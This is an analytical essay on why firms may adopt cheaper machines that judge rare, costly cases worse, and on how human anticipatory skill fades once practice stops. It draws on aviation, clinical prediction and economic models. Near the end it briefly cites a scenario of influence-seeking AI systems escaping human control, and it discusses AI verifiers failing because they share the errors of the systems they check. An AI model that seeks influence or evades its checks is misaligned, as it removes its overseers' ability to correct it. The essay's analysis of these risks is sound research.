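# Cheaper but worse-judging automation and the loss of anticipatory skill

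## What is given up when a cheaper machine takes over a judgment task

Judgment tasks, such as flying an aircraft, approving a loan, reading a scan or checking a weld, require someone to assess a situation and decide what to do. Firms increasingly give these tasks to machines, which usually cost less than people and often do as well or better on ordinary cases. Engineers and psychologists have worried for decades about what is lost, and economists have asked whether markets would account for the loss. Much of the worry is about foresight. People who do a job for years can become good at seeing trouble before it arrives. A machine that handles the routine work well may lack that ability, while the people who had it stop practising.

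The airline autopilot is the best-documented case. An autopilot holds a preset heading and altitude, and an auto-throttle controls speed by setting engine power. On current aircraft the crew can load a route into a computer and let the automation fly it from just after take-off until landing. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cited an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time. Automation reduces pilots' workload and fuel use, and it allows aircraft above 29,000 feet to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, half the old minimum. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, concluded in its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) that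 automated systems had contributed significantly to safety, at a time when the accident rate was the lowest ever.

The same working group found that pilots frequently head off risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them for this. Autopilots don't attempt some of what pilots do. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 airline pilots about unplanned events on routine flights. Pilots described, for instance, announcing a bird strike over the shared radio frequency so that the crew behind could act on it at once. An autopilot following its programmed route does not use such messages.

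So a machine can be the better buy on average and still be worse at foreseeing some kinds of trouble. Invented numbers make the puzzle plain. Take 10,000 decisions, ten of which are rare costly cases, meaning uncommon situations in which missing the early signs causes a large loss. A person gets 5 percent of the ordinary decisions wrong and catches eight of the ten rare cases. A machine gets 2 percent of the ordinary decisions wrong and misses all ten. The person makes about 500 mistakes and the machine about 210, and a manager who counts mistakes will choose the machine. Yet the machine avoids 300 ordinary mistakes at the price of eight extra disasters, so it is the worse judge whenever one disaster costs more than about 37 ordinary mistakes. (A firm's own sum, its adoption rule, also includes the money the machine saves and leaves out losses that fall on other people.)

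### Foresight and judgment

Anticipatory skill is the ability to see what is likely to happen next and act before it does. Psychological research on it stems largely from work on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how the situation will develop. A pilot on approach sees the distance to a slower aircraft ahead, understands that the gap is closing, and foresees that the other aircraft will still be on the runway when she arrives. Her anticipatory skill lies in foreseeing this and deciding to slow down now. This skill depends on the first two levels, and Endsley names attention and working memory as the main limits on the whole process. Machines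 have an advantage in perception because they can read gauges without tiring, but this does not guarantee that they can project well, least of all in a situation their designers never considered.

The NASA interviews illustrate projection in daily work. Pilots anticipated when a published arrival procedure would not work in that day's conditions, when a colleague lacked some piece of knowledge, and when time or fuel would run short. They kept an alternative plan ready and knew what condition would make them switch to it.

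Some economists use "judgment" for a different ability. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, describe a decision as choosing an action x when the state of the world, θ, is uncertain. Each pairing of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal about which θ is likely, and the decision-maker picks the x with the highest expected payoff given that signal. Standard decision theory assumes u is known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and use "judgment" to mean the effort of finding out what u is. Their example is a bank that sees a credit-card transaction. If a good fraud detector puts the chance of fraud at 10 percent, the bank still has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a thief through before it can decide whether to refuse the payment.

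In 2019, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed that only people could exercise judgment. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they divide judgment into payoff judgment, which is knowing the right action in a given state, and opportunity judgment, which is spotting a chance to start or improve something. They now model generative AI as supplying aspects of both.

On these definitions anticipatory skill is mostly prediction, which weakens the common reassurance that cheap machine prediction leaves judgment to people and makes it more valuable. That may well be true, but a radiologist who still decides whether a biopsy is worth the risk can lose, or never acquire, the ability to notice the odd shadow that should have raised the question. In the invented example above, judgment determines how many ordinary mistakes a disaster is equivalent to, for comparison with the threshold of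 37, while foresight determines how many of the ten rare cases anyone catches. Opportunity judgment is closer to foresight because it involves noticing something nobody asked about, though Agrawal and colleagues are concerned with improvements, not dangers.

### Why foresight is hard to measure

Buyers and managers cannot measure foresight quickly or at low cost, so it is hard to write into contracts. One reason is that the cases that test foresight are rare. Suppose fatal accidents happen once in ten million flights, and an airline makes a million flights a year. Its chance of a year without a fatal accident is about 90 percent. If a loss of foresight doubled the risk, the chance would still be 82 percent. Even ten years without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that foresight was intact, since the chance of that is 37 percent at the original risk and 14 percent at the doubled risk.

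The effects also come late. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at roughly that accident rate, a change in safety practice can take up to six years to show in the statistics. Thousands of other things change in the meantime, so nobody can trace the result to one decision. By then, a manager who cut manual practice to save money would probably have left the job.

Successful human judgment also leaves little record. Accidents are investigated, but a flight on which someone averted an accident usually ends in an ordinary landing. Pilots told the NASA interviewers that adapting to routine disturbances was simply part of the job, which is a reason not to report it. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wrote in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that hazards pilots manage well regularly go unnoticed. The union has an interest in making this point, but the PARC/CAST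 Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which also included manufacturers and regulators, likewise found very few data sources that capture pilots or controllers overcoming a bad situation.

Accident records distort comparisons between people and machines because they include the flights on which people failed and omit those on which people prevented an accident. Analysts implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and advocates of full automation cite such figures as a reason to remove the human. Holbrook and colleagues answer by comparing this bias to a Second World War case in which Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. The planners' sample left out failures instead of successes. By the working group's count, crews deal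 with an equipment malfunction on 20 percent of flights, and most of those flights end normally.

None of this proves that human foresight is very valuable. The absence of records is consistent with pilots averting many accidents or few, and a count of malfunctions does not show how many would have ended badly without a person on board. Foresight can be at least partly measured. In recorded flight data, the NASA team found crews resetting their speed or slowing their descent in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. But measuring foresight takes money and a reason to look, and a firm that has just bought a cheaper machine may have neither.

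### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

Any claim that people foresee things machines miss has to account for evidence that simple statistical formulas often predict as well as or better than people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared such formulas with human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes from success at college to violence. Grove and Meehl later contrasted the formulas, which use an equation or table to produce a probability, with impressions formed "in the head". The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A much larger review in 2000 supported his finding. Of 136 comparisons, mainly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

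Statistical models can judge better than people largely because they are consistent, whereas people shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. He fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because it applied the same weights every time.

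Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula. A broken-leg cue is a rare fact that a person can see, that the formula leaves out, and that should change the prediction. The example is persuasive because the injury is certain and its effect on cinema-going is nearly so. Most hunches have neither kind of certainty, and a forecaster who treats too many facts as broken-leg cues will do worse than the formula. The importance of the exception in a particular trade therefore depends on how often real cues turn up, how much they matter, and whether people can tell them from false ones. Average accuracy over a few hundred cases is little help in judging this, because it counts each case with a real cue as just one among the rest.

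In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of experts such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition can develop only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs that had not all reached the medical literature. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because any reliable public cue would already be reflected in the price. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because a bad intuition feels much like a good one.

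These conditions are reasons to doubt human foresight as well as to trust it, because people get little practice with rare disasters. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding had been unexpectedly damaged. Their experience of ordinary fires had not prepared them for it. Human foresight is probably most trustworthy where the early signs are common, even if the disaster is rare. For example, pilots often have to correct an approach that is getting too fast, and they find out within minutes whether they did so in time.

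The conditions Kahneman and Klein list for using a formula include an adequate set of variables, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Broken-leg cases violate the first two almost by definition. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising algorithms, but warn that supervisors grow passive when an algorithm is in charge.

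### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is so hard. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the cockpit. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

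Automation makes it harder for the operator both to monitor the process and to take over when something goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. By the time the operator takes over, something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than average, but the operator has had less practice than before. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Bainbridge feared that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skill of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Skill erosion includes both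 the decline of an ability in those who had it and the failure of newcomers to gain it.

Bainbridge argued that a person controlling a process keeps in mind a running set of predictions and decisions about it, rather than a list of readings. These take time to build, so manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get the feel of the plant. An operator called in suddenly from monitoring has the readings but lacks the foresight that Endsley calls projection.

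Bainbridge's paper draws on scattered studies, and some of them count against its argument. In one that she cites, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore reduce foresight or improve it, depending on how people use the attention it frees. She also proposed remedies, such as a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or practice on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which almost never need a person, may need the greatest spending on training, even though that spending looks most wasteful in a normal year.

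### Three separate questions

Arguments about automation and foresight often confuse three questions, though a yes to one does not imply a yes to another. Is the machine worse than the person at seeing trouble coming? Do market pressures lead people to use it even when it is worse overall, with all losses counted? Do people lose the skill after the machine takes over?

Autopilots are worse than a good crew at some kinds of anticipation, but the market's choice to use them looks sound so far, given the accident record. That record reflects autopilots and pilots working together, so it is weak evidence about either alone. There is reason to worry about pilots' skill, because the working group found weaknesses in manual flying and pilots now have fewer opportunities to practise it. In lending, Kahneman and Klein regard the replacement of loan officers by algorithms as a clear improvement, with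 fairer and faster decisions at lower cost. If they are right, loan officers may have lost a skill without borrowers or banks losing much.

These questions also need different evidence. To find out whether the machine judges worse, researchers have to compare person and machine on the same cases, including enough rare ones. Whether the market errs depends on the total loss, and therefore on who bore it, how soon anyone noticed and whether the firm reversed its decision. To find out whether skill erodes, researchers have to test the people themselves, either before and after the machine is introduced or with and without it.

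If skill fades, a firm that compares its machine with its staff after ten years of automation will find that the machine judges better, and may conclude that it gave up nothing. The comparison would be accurate, but automation would already have weakened the staff's judgment.

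## Economic theory: when markets choose the cheaper but worse judge

A firm can adopt a machine that does more harm than good even when its calculations are correct, because it weighs the money it saves only against the losses it expects to pay for. Those losses leave out part of the harm from worse judgment. Economists have described several ways this can happen. Most of their models predate modern AI and concern things like used cars and prisons, but they apply fairly directly to machines.

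### The adoption rule

Take a firm whose staff judge a stream of similar cases, and a machine that could judge them instead. The firm automates if

s > φ · p · (mA − mH) · L

where

- s is the saving per case, counting wages, the cost of the machine and any ordinary mistakes the machine avoids;
- p is the frequency of rare costly cases;
- mA and mH are the shares of those cases that the machine and the human miss;
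- L is the loss from each miss;
- φ (phi) is the share of the loss that the firm pays and notices.

The expression to the right of φ is the average extra loss per case from worse judgment. Society gains from automation only if the inequality holds with φ = 1, because someone bears the whole loss even if the firm does not. The uncounted loss is the part the firm leaves out.

Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year and the machine saves $5 on each, or $500,000 in total. On average, one case a year is a rare one that costs $2 million if missed. The human misses 40 percent of such cases and the machine 80 percent, so automation raises expected losses by $800,000 a year. Automating therefore costs society a net $300,000 a year, yet it is profitable for any firm that bears less than 62.5 percent of the losses (φ below 0.625, which is 500,000 divided by 800,000).

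The firm would have trouble learning this from experience. If rare cases arrive at random, it would see no losses in about 45 percent of years with the machine and 67 percent of years with the human. Over five years the machine causes four losses on average and the human two, but there is a 24 percent chance that the machine causes two or fewer. A trial before adoption helps even less, because a test on 10,000 past cases has only about a one in ten chance of including a rare one.

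φ is the share of losses a firm pays for multiplied by the share of those it traces to the machine, and which of the two is low affects whether the firm ever reverses its decision to automate. A firm that pays for 80 percent of the losses but traces only three quarters of those to the machine has a φ of 0.6, so it automates. If a better review of accidents later traces all of them, φ rises to 0.8, the expected cost per case goes from $4.80 to $6.40, and the firm should go back to people if it can still find them. A firm that pays for only half of the losses has no reason to go back even if it traces all of them, because its φ can't exceed 0.5.

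Delay can also lead a firm to automate when it shouldn't. A firm that pays the full loss five years later, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, values the $8 of extra loss per case at just under $5 and automates. At 3 percent, which is closer to the rates governments use for public projects, the same loss is worth $6.90 and automation is still a mistake.

φ can also be greater than one. Passengers might desert an airline after a crash that software caused, and the airline could then lose more than the crash cost society, since much of its lost business goes to rivals. If the rare cases in the example were half as common, automation would gain society $1 a case, but a firm with φ above 1.25 would refuse it. So the adoption rule allows for too little automation as well as too much.

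### Why firms and buyers leave losses out

The simplest reason for a low φ is that the loss falls on people who have no dealings with the firm, such as those who live under a flight path. Limited liability also lowers φ. A firm with $1 million of assets can't pay more than half of a $2 million loss, so its φ is at most 0.5. Insurance can lower φ further if the insurer doesn't know the firm has changed its methods and keeps charging the old premium.

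Customers who bear the loss from worse judgment can give a firm a reason to keep better judgment by paying more for it, but only if they can tell the difference. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of what happens when buyers can't. In his example, the quality of used cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But buyers see only the price. At any price up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than the price will sell, so the average quality on offer is half the price. Buyers value such a car at only three quarters of the price, so no trade takes place.

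The same can happen with judgment. If the losses in the worked example fall on customers, customers would be willing to pay $8 a case more for human judgment that costs the firm $5 more. If they can't tell which firms still use people, they pay every firm the same, and a firm that keeps its staff is $5 a case worse off than its rivals. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can counteract the problem. A guarantee raises φ, but it works badly when customers can't show that a missed warning caused their loss.

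Carl Shapiro worked out how far brand names can help in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A firm with a good name can secretly cut quality and keep charging a high price until customers find out. Honesty is worthwhile only if the price exceeds the cost of good quality by a premium of at least r · (cG − cB), where cG and cB are the costs of good quality and of the worst quality on sale, and r is the interest rate over the time customers take to find out. In the worked example, cG − cB is $5. At an annual interest rate of 10 percent, customers who find out within a year need to pay a premium of only 50 cents, or $5.50 in total, which is well below the $8 that human judgment is worth to them. If they take ten years, the premium is about $8 and the total about $13, which nobody will pay.

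Reputation works in this example only if the delay is no longer than about five years. The records of a firm this size take roughly that long to start showing a difference between the machine and the human, so reputation barely works here. A larger firm, with ten million cases a year, would have about 80 losses annually with the machine and 40 with people, and customers or journalists could notice the difference within months. Smaller firms could get some of the same benefit by pooling their records.

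A monopolist may drop good judgment even when customers can see its quality. Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist who charges everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the customers closest to leaving, because they limit how far the price can rise. It would be better for society if quality suited the average customer. Suppose customers value human foresight at $8 a case on average, but those closest to leaving value it at $3. The monopolist can raise the price by only about $3 without losing them, and so drops the service if it costs $5 a case. This corresponds to a φ of 0.375. If instead the customers closest to leaving are the most anxious ones, the monopolist will provide more foresight than is worth having.

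### Contracts and bonuses

Governments and large firms often buy judgment from contractors. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private company to run it. In their model, the manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Effort e reduces costs by c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e). The contract can't prevent this because nobody can list in advance every way of doing the job worse. A contractor might, for instance, hire cheaper guards without breaking any clause.

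Cost-cutting effort is ideal when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, meaning the last dollar of effort saves a dollar after subtracting the damage to quality. A private contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the damage, so he continues until c′(e) = 1. If each dollar of savings does 50 cents of damage, society gains only 50 cents from the contractor's last dollar of effort.

Government employees err in the opposite direction. They need permission for any change and have to share the gains, so even an irreplaceable employee stops when another dollar of effort would still yield $2 of net gain. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors always have lower costs but may deliver higher or lower quality. In-house provision is clearly better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either quality improvements matter little or employees have good enough incentives to make them.

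Hart and colleagues' model assumes that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves. The worked example breaks that assumption, with $8 of damage for $5 of savings, so it is a stronger case against leaving the choice to a contractor than any they consider. But they also describe private supply as exactly right when buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of quality, because a supplier who cuts quality then has to accept a correspondingly lower price. They thought that buyers could judge quality for most goods, plausibly for education, and probably not for health. Medical patients and airline passengers both seem to have to take foresight on trust, so I would put it with health.

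Even a firm that bears the whole loss has to get its own managers and staff to care about it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The employer sets bonus rates α on the measured results, and the best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the worker's effort on each task, B(t) the benefit to the employer, C(t) the cost to the worker, Σ the noise in the measurements and r the worker's dislike of risk. The last term is the price of making someone's pay depend on luck. A bonus for foresight that turned on one event a year would depend almost entirely on luck, so it would be very expensive.

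When an employer rewards only what it can count, workers give less attention to everything else. Piece rates, for example, can raise output but lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students to improve her performance rating. They found that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure volume well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, provided workers do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

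A manager whose bonus depends on cost per case is in the same position as the teacher, and will tend to buy the machine even if the owners lose by it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that employers should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. For automation, this suggests giving the machine the easily measured work and keeping people, on fixed pay, for the rest. But that only works if the two kinds of work can be separated, and there is reason to doubt this because, as Bainbridge observed, operators foresee trouble because they have been running the process.

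### When lower quality is a good bargain

Lower quality can be a net gain if the lower price is worth more than the quality lost. Discount shops have fewer assistants and plainer premises than department stores, but many customers prefer them because they charge less. Hart and colleagues make a similar point about airlines. State carriers may have offered excessively high quality because governments liked to provide jobs, so lower quality at a private airline is not evidence of inefficiency. If the loss from a miss in the worked example were $1 million instead of $2 million, the machine would cause $4 of damage per case and save $5, so keeping people would be a mistake.

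A lower price can also bring a service to people who had none. Suppose the machine costs $1 a case and still catches one in five of the rare cases, so examining a case that nobody would otherwise have looked at brings $4 of expected benefit. If the lower price doubles the number of cases examined, the $300,000 annual loss in the original example disappears. This seems to be the best argument for adopting a mediocre judge where skilled people are scarce.

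The comparison with discount shops is limited, though, because shoppers can see that there are fewer assistants and can go elsewhere if they mind. Customers who cannot see a loss of foresight have not accepted it in exchange for a lower price, so their willingness to buy is weak evidence that they are better off.

### So-so automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo coined the term "so-so" for technologies that are just good enough to replace workers but raise productivity only a little. One of their examples is automated customer service. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they separate two effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers in other tasks that results from cheaper production. If a machine does for $19 what a worker did for $20, the worker loses a $20 task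 while the economy gains $1, so the productivity effect is too small to make up for the displacement.

So-so automation differs from automation with hidden losses. A so-so machine may do the job as well as a person, but its gain is small because it is not much cheaper. The machine in the worked example appears to be a clear improvement because it saves $5 on every case, but it is worse than so-so once the $8 hidden loss is counted. If hidden losses are common, some technologies that look productive in company accounts are so-so or worse. Taxes can add to the problem, because part of s may be payroll tax that the firm no longer pays, which is a saving to the firm but not to society.

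*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a different harm that firms ignore. In its model, N identical firms sell partly to the sector's own workers. Replacing a worker with AI saves the firm s, but the worker then has less to spend, which lowers the sector's revenue by D. The firm that automated loses only D/N of this. Each further task is harder to automate, with k setting how quickly the difficulty rises, so each firm automates a share (s − D/N)/k of its tasks, while a share of (s − D)/k would maximise the firms' joint profits. Each firm's choice amounts to the adoption rule with φ = 1/N. The only remedy that works in the model is a tax equal to the part of D that the firm ignores.

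In their illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and dismissed workers recover 30 percent of what they lose. Firms in a highly competitive market then automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. If workers instead spend 5 percent of their income in the sector, which is more realistic for most single industries, the excess falls from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

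The model assumes that AI and people do equally good work, so it does not apply directly to automation that judges worse. Its result about competition is still relevant. Competition solves the problem Hart and colleagues describe if buyers can judge quality, but it makes things worse in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, because each firm bears a smaller share of the harm when it has more rivals. An accident that frightens customers away from a whole industry also spreads the harm across firms, so each firm will do too little to prevent it.

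### Partial automation

Firms can also automate part of a task. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) assume that a firm uses AI when computing plus human review and correction costs less than having a person do the work. If a worker earns $30 an hour and takes 12 minutes to review AI output that replaces an hour of work, review costs $6 and the firm uses AI if computing costs less than $24. Esposito and Zhang also assume that both methods deliver the same accepted output, which is reasonable when reviewers can recognise a bad result. But a reviewer who does not notice that the AI missed a warning will accept the output, and the firm's comparison will leave out the cost of the miss.

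In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI. Greater accuracy requires more data, more computing and larger models, and each has diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more than getting to good. A more accurate AI saves people time by leaving them less uncertainty to resolve. The firm stops improving the AI when the next step costs more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest.

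Li and colleagues applied this to 420 tasks that computer vision could affect, across 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 experts and workers to establish how accurately each task must be done. They found that it is worthwhile for a single firm to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread its development costs over the whole economy.

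These results are a good reason to expect people and machines to keep sharing many tasks, but they have little bearing on foresight. The required accuracy is an average over all cases. In the worked example, when the machine replaces the human, its worse performance on rare cases lowers average accuracy by 0.0004 percentage points, which no survey of experts would detect.

A mixture can still be better than either extreme in the worked example. Suppose a screening program sends 10 percent of cases to people and the rest to the machine, and that the 10 percent includes half of the rare costly cases. The mixture then misses 60 percent of the rare cases.

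| Arrangement | Saving per year | Extra expected loss | Gain to society | Gain to a firm with φ = 0.5 | Gain to a firm with φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Machine only | $500,000 | $800,000 | −$300,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |
| Mixture | $450,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |

The mixture is best for society, and a firm would prefer the machine alone only if it ignored more than seven eighths of the loss. Good screening would therefore remove most of the conflict between the firm's interest and society's. However, the 10 percent of cases that the program sends to people must include at least 44 percent of the rare ones, and picking those out itself requires foresight. If the program chose at random, the mixture would lose society $270,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that people who see only selected cases stay as skilled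 as they were, which may not hold once they stop doing routine ones.

### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat verification as central to the problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

1. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the computing power and knowledge available. Firms use a machine once this cost falls below the wage. As computing power grows, the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply rises towards 100 percent.
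2. The cost of verifying a task is w · t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment takes years.
3. People check the work only if verification costs less than a budget B, the most that anyone is willing to pay for it. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check are safe. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check form a "runaway risk zone".
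4. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It widens as computing power grows, because the cost of checking depends on human time and experience.
5. Firms deploy machines in the risk zone anyway, because they keep the savings and other people bear much of the loss.

MIT Sloan illustrates the gap with software, where AI systems write more code than people can review, and the code often ships anyway. Catalini and colleagues add that experts who correct a machine produce data that will later be used to replace them, and that newcomers lose the routine work that used to give them experience.

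The claim that automation gets cheaper faster than verification is mostly an assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model. Computing power appears in the formula for the cost of automating but not in the one for the cost of checking, and the model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. When they allow AI to check AI, the cost of checking falls too and the measured gap closes. They then bring the problem back by assuming that the machine and its checker make the same mistakes.

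This is plausible for two similar models, especially in rare, costly cases, since any system that learns from past records will have seen few of them. It is less plausible when the checker works differently from the model it checks. Catalini and colleagues themselves count mathematical proofs as easy to verify.

The model also counts unverified work as adding nothing to output. In the worked example, the unchecked machine handles 99,999 cases out of 100,000 at least as well as a person would, and all the harm comes from the remaining one. Counting all unchecked work as worthless greatly exaggerates that harm.

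The gap can understate how much work goes unchecked. Suppose machines can do half of all tasks and people can afford to check half. The gap is zero, but if the two halves don't overlap, nobody checks any of the machines' work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that what matters is the share of tasks that machines do and people can't check, but they base the rest of the model on the gap.

Their claims about experts also depend on how pay varies with experience. If pay is fixed, losing experienced people makes checking more expensive. But they also suggest that pay may rise more than proportionally with experience. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much, checking costs twice as much with the more experienced expert, so losing experience would make checking cheaper.

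Under mild assumptions, spending on checking is harder to justify when outcomes become known late, and a firm that pays for less of the harm will spend less on checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit trails, all of which would raise φ. Liability is a weaker remedy for lost foresight than for most harms, because a court can make a firm pay only for losses that someone has traced to it.

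In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, argued more broadly that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. He expected the economy to gradually come to pursue the measurable ones. The adoption rule only partly supports this conclusion, because courts, regulators and customers can raise φ once enough losses come to light. Christiano's conclusion also requires that they fail to correct the drift, perhaps because they rely on the same measures. The second part of his essay describes a more drastic outcome, in which AI systems that seek influence escape human control. Economic models of hidden quality can't settle whether that will happen, because it depends on what highly capable AI systems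 would do.

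## Economic theory: how skill is lost once practice stops

In the adoption rule, the rate at which people miss rare costly cases is fixed. That is reasonable on the day a firm buys the machine. But people learn a job by doing it, so a firm that gives the job to a machine also changes how good its people will be at it in five years. That change affects whether automation was a good choice and whether anyone still has the skill to tell.

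### Learning by doing, and who pays for it

Kenneth Arrow gave the idea its standard form in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Part of his evidence came from aircraft factories, where the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was proportional to N^(-1/3), so the eighth took about half as much labour as the first. Arrow treated this experience as a by-product of production. Firms don't budget for it, so a firm that stops doing the work can lose the experience without recording the loss in its accounts. He also concluded that firms would invest too little, because others benefit from what each one learns.

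Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) explains why a firm may not pay to replace the lost practice. It distinguishes general skill, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific skill, which is useful only at her present one. Suppose a machine can do a junior's ordinary cases for $20,000 a year less than she can, but a year of handling them would make her worth $10,000 a year more for the next ten years. The practice is worth $100,000 before discounting. If the skill is general and rival firms can see that she has improved, they will offer her the extra $10,000, and her employer must match the offer or lose her. Either way, the employer recovers none of the $20,000 it spent on her practice. This problem hardly arose before the machine arrived, because the junior's work paid for her practice.

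Becker argued that the trainee should pay for her training by accepting a lower wage, since she gets the benefit. This works only if she can live on the lower wage or borrow against her future earnings, and few lenders would accept a promise of good judgment as security.

Firms do pay for some general training. In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that this happens because changing jobs is costly and rivals can't easily tell how good a worker is. If the employer in the example can keep $3,000 of the extra $10,000 each year, it recovers its money if the junior stays for seven years but not if she stays for five. When rivals can't see a worker's foresight, she can't use it to get a raise elsewhere, so her employer has more reason to pay to develop it, provided that the employer can see it.

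### The worked example over time

In the worked example, the machine saves the firm $500,000 a year, but the staff catch 60 percent of rare cases and the machine catches only 20 percent, a difference worth $800,000. Suppose the firm automates anyway and moves the staff to other work, and their catch rate then falls by 10 percent of its current value each year.

| Years since automation | Staff catch rate | Yearly value of the staff's advantage | Apparent yearly gain from keeping the machine |
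|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $800,000 | −$300,000 |
| 1 | 54% | $680,000 | −$180,000 |
| 2 | 48.6% | $572,000 | −$72,000 |
| 3 | 43.7% | $475,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | 35.4% | $309,000 | $191,000 |
| 7 | 28.7% | $174,000 | $326,000 |

By the third year, a fair comparison favours the machine over the firm's own staff because the staff have lost skill, even though the machine hasn't improved. Society still loses $300,000 a year compared with a firm whose staff had stayed in practice, but the firm no longer has such staff to compare with the machine.

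Because skill fades, a firm also has limited time to correct a mistake. For the firm whose φ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after a better review of accidents, going back to people is worthwhile immediately and after one year, when the staff's advantage is worth $544,000 to the firm. After two years the advantage is worth only $458,000, and going back is no longer worthwhile. An inquiry that took three years to report would therefore come too late to make going back worthwhile, even if its findings were correct.

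If the firm brings the staff back after seven years, it has to pay to retrain them. Suppose practice closes a quarter of the gap to the old 60 percent each year. The firm then loses a net $326,000 in the first year, $170,000 in the second and $52,000 in the third, before any fees for instructors. It gains from the fourth year on but doesn't recover the early losses until the eighth. The investment is worthwhile at a discount rate of 10 percent but not at 25 percent, and a manager who expects to move on in three years wouldn't make it.

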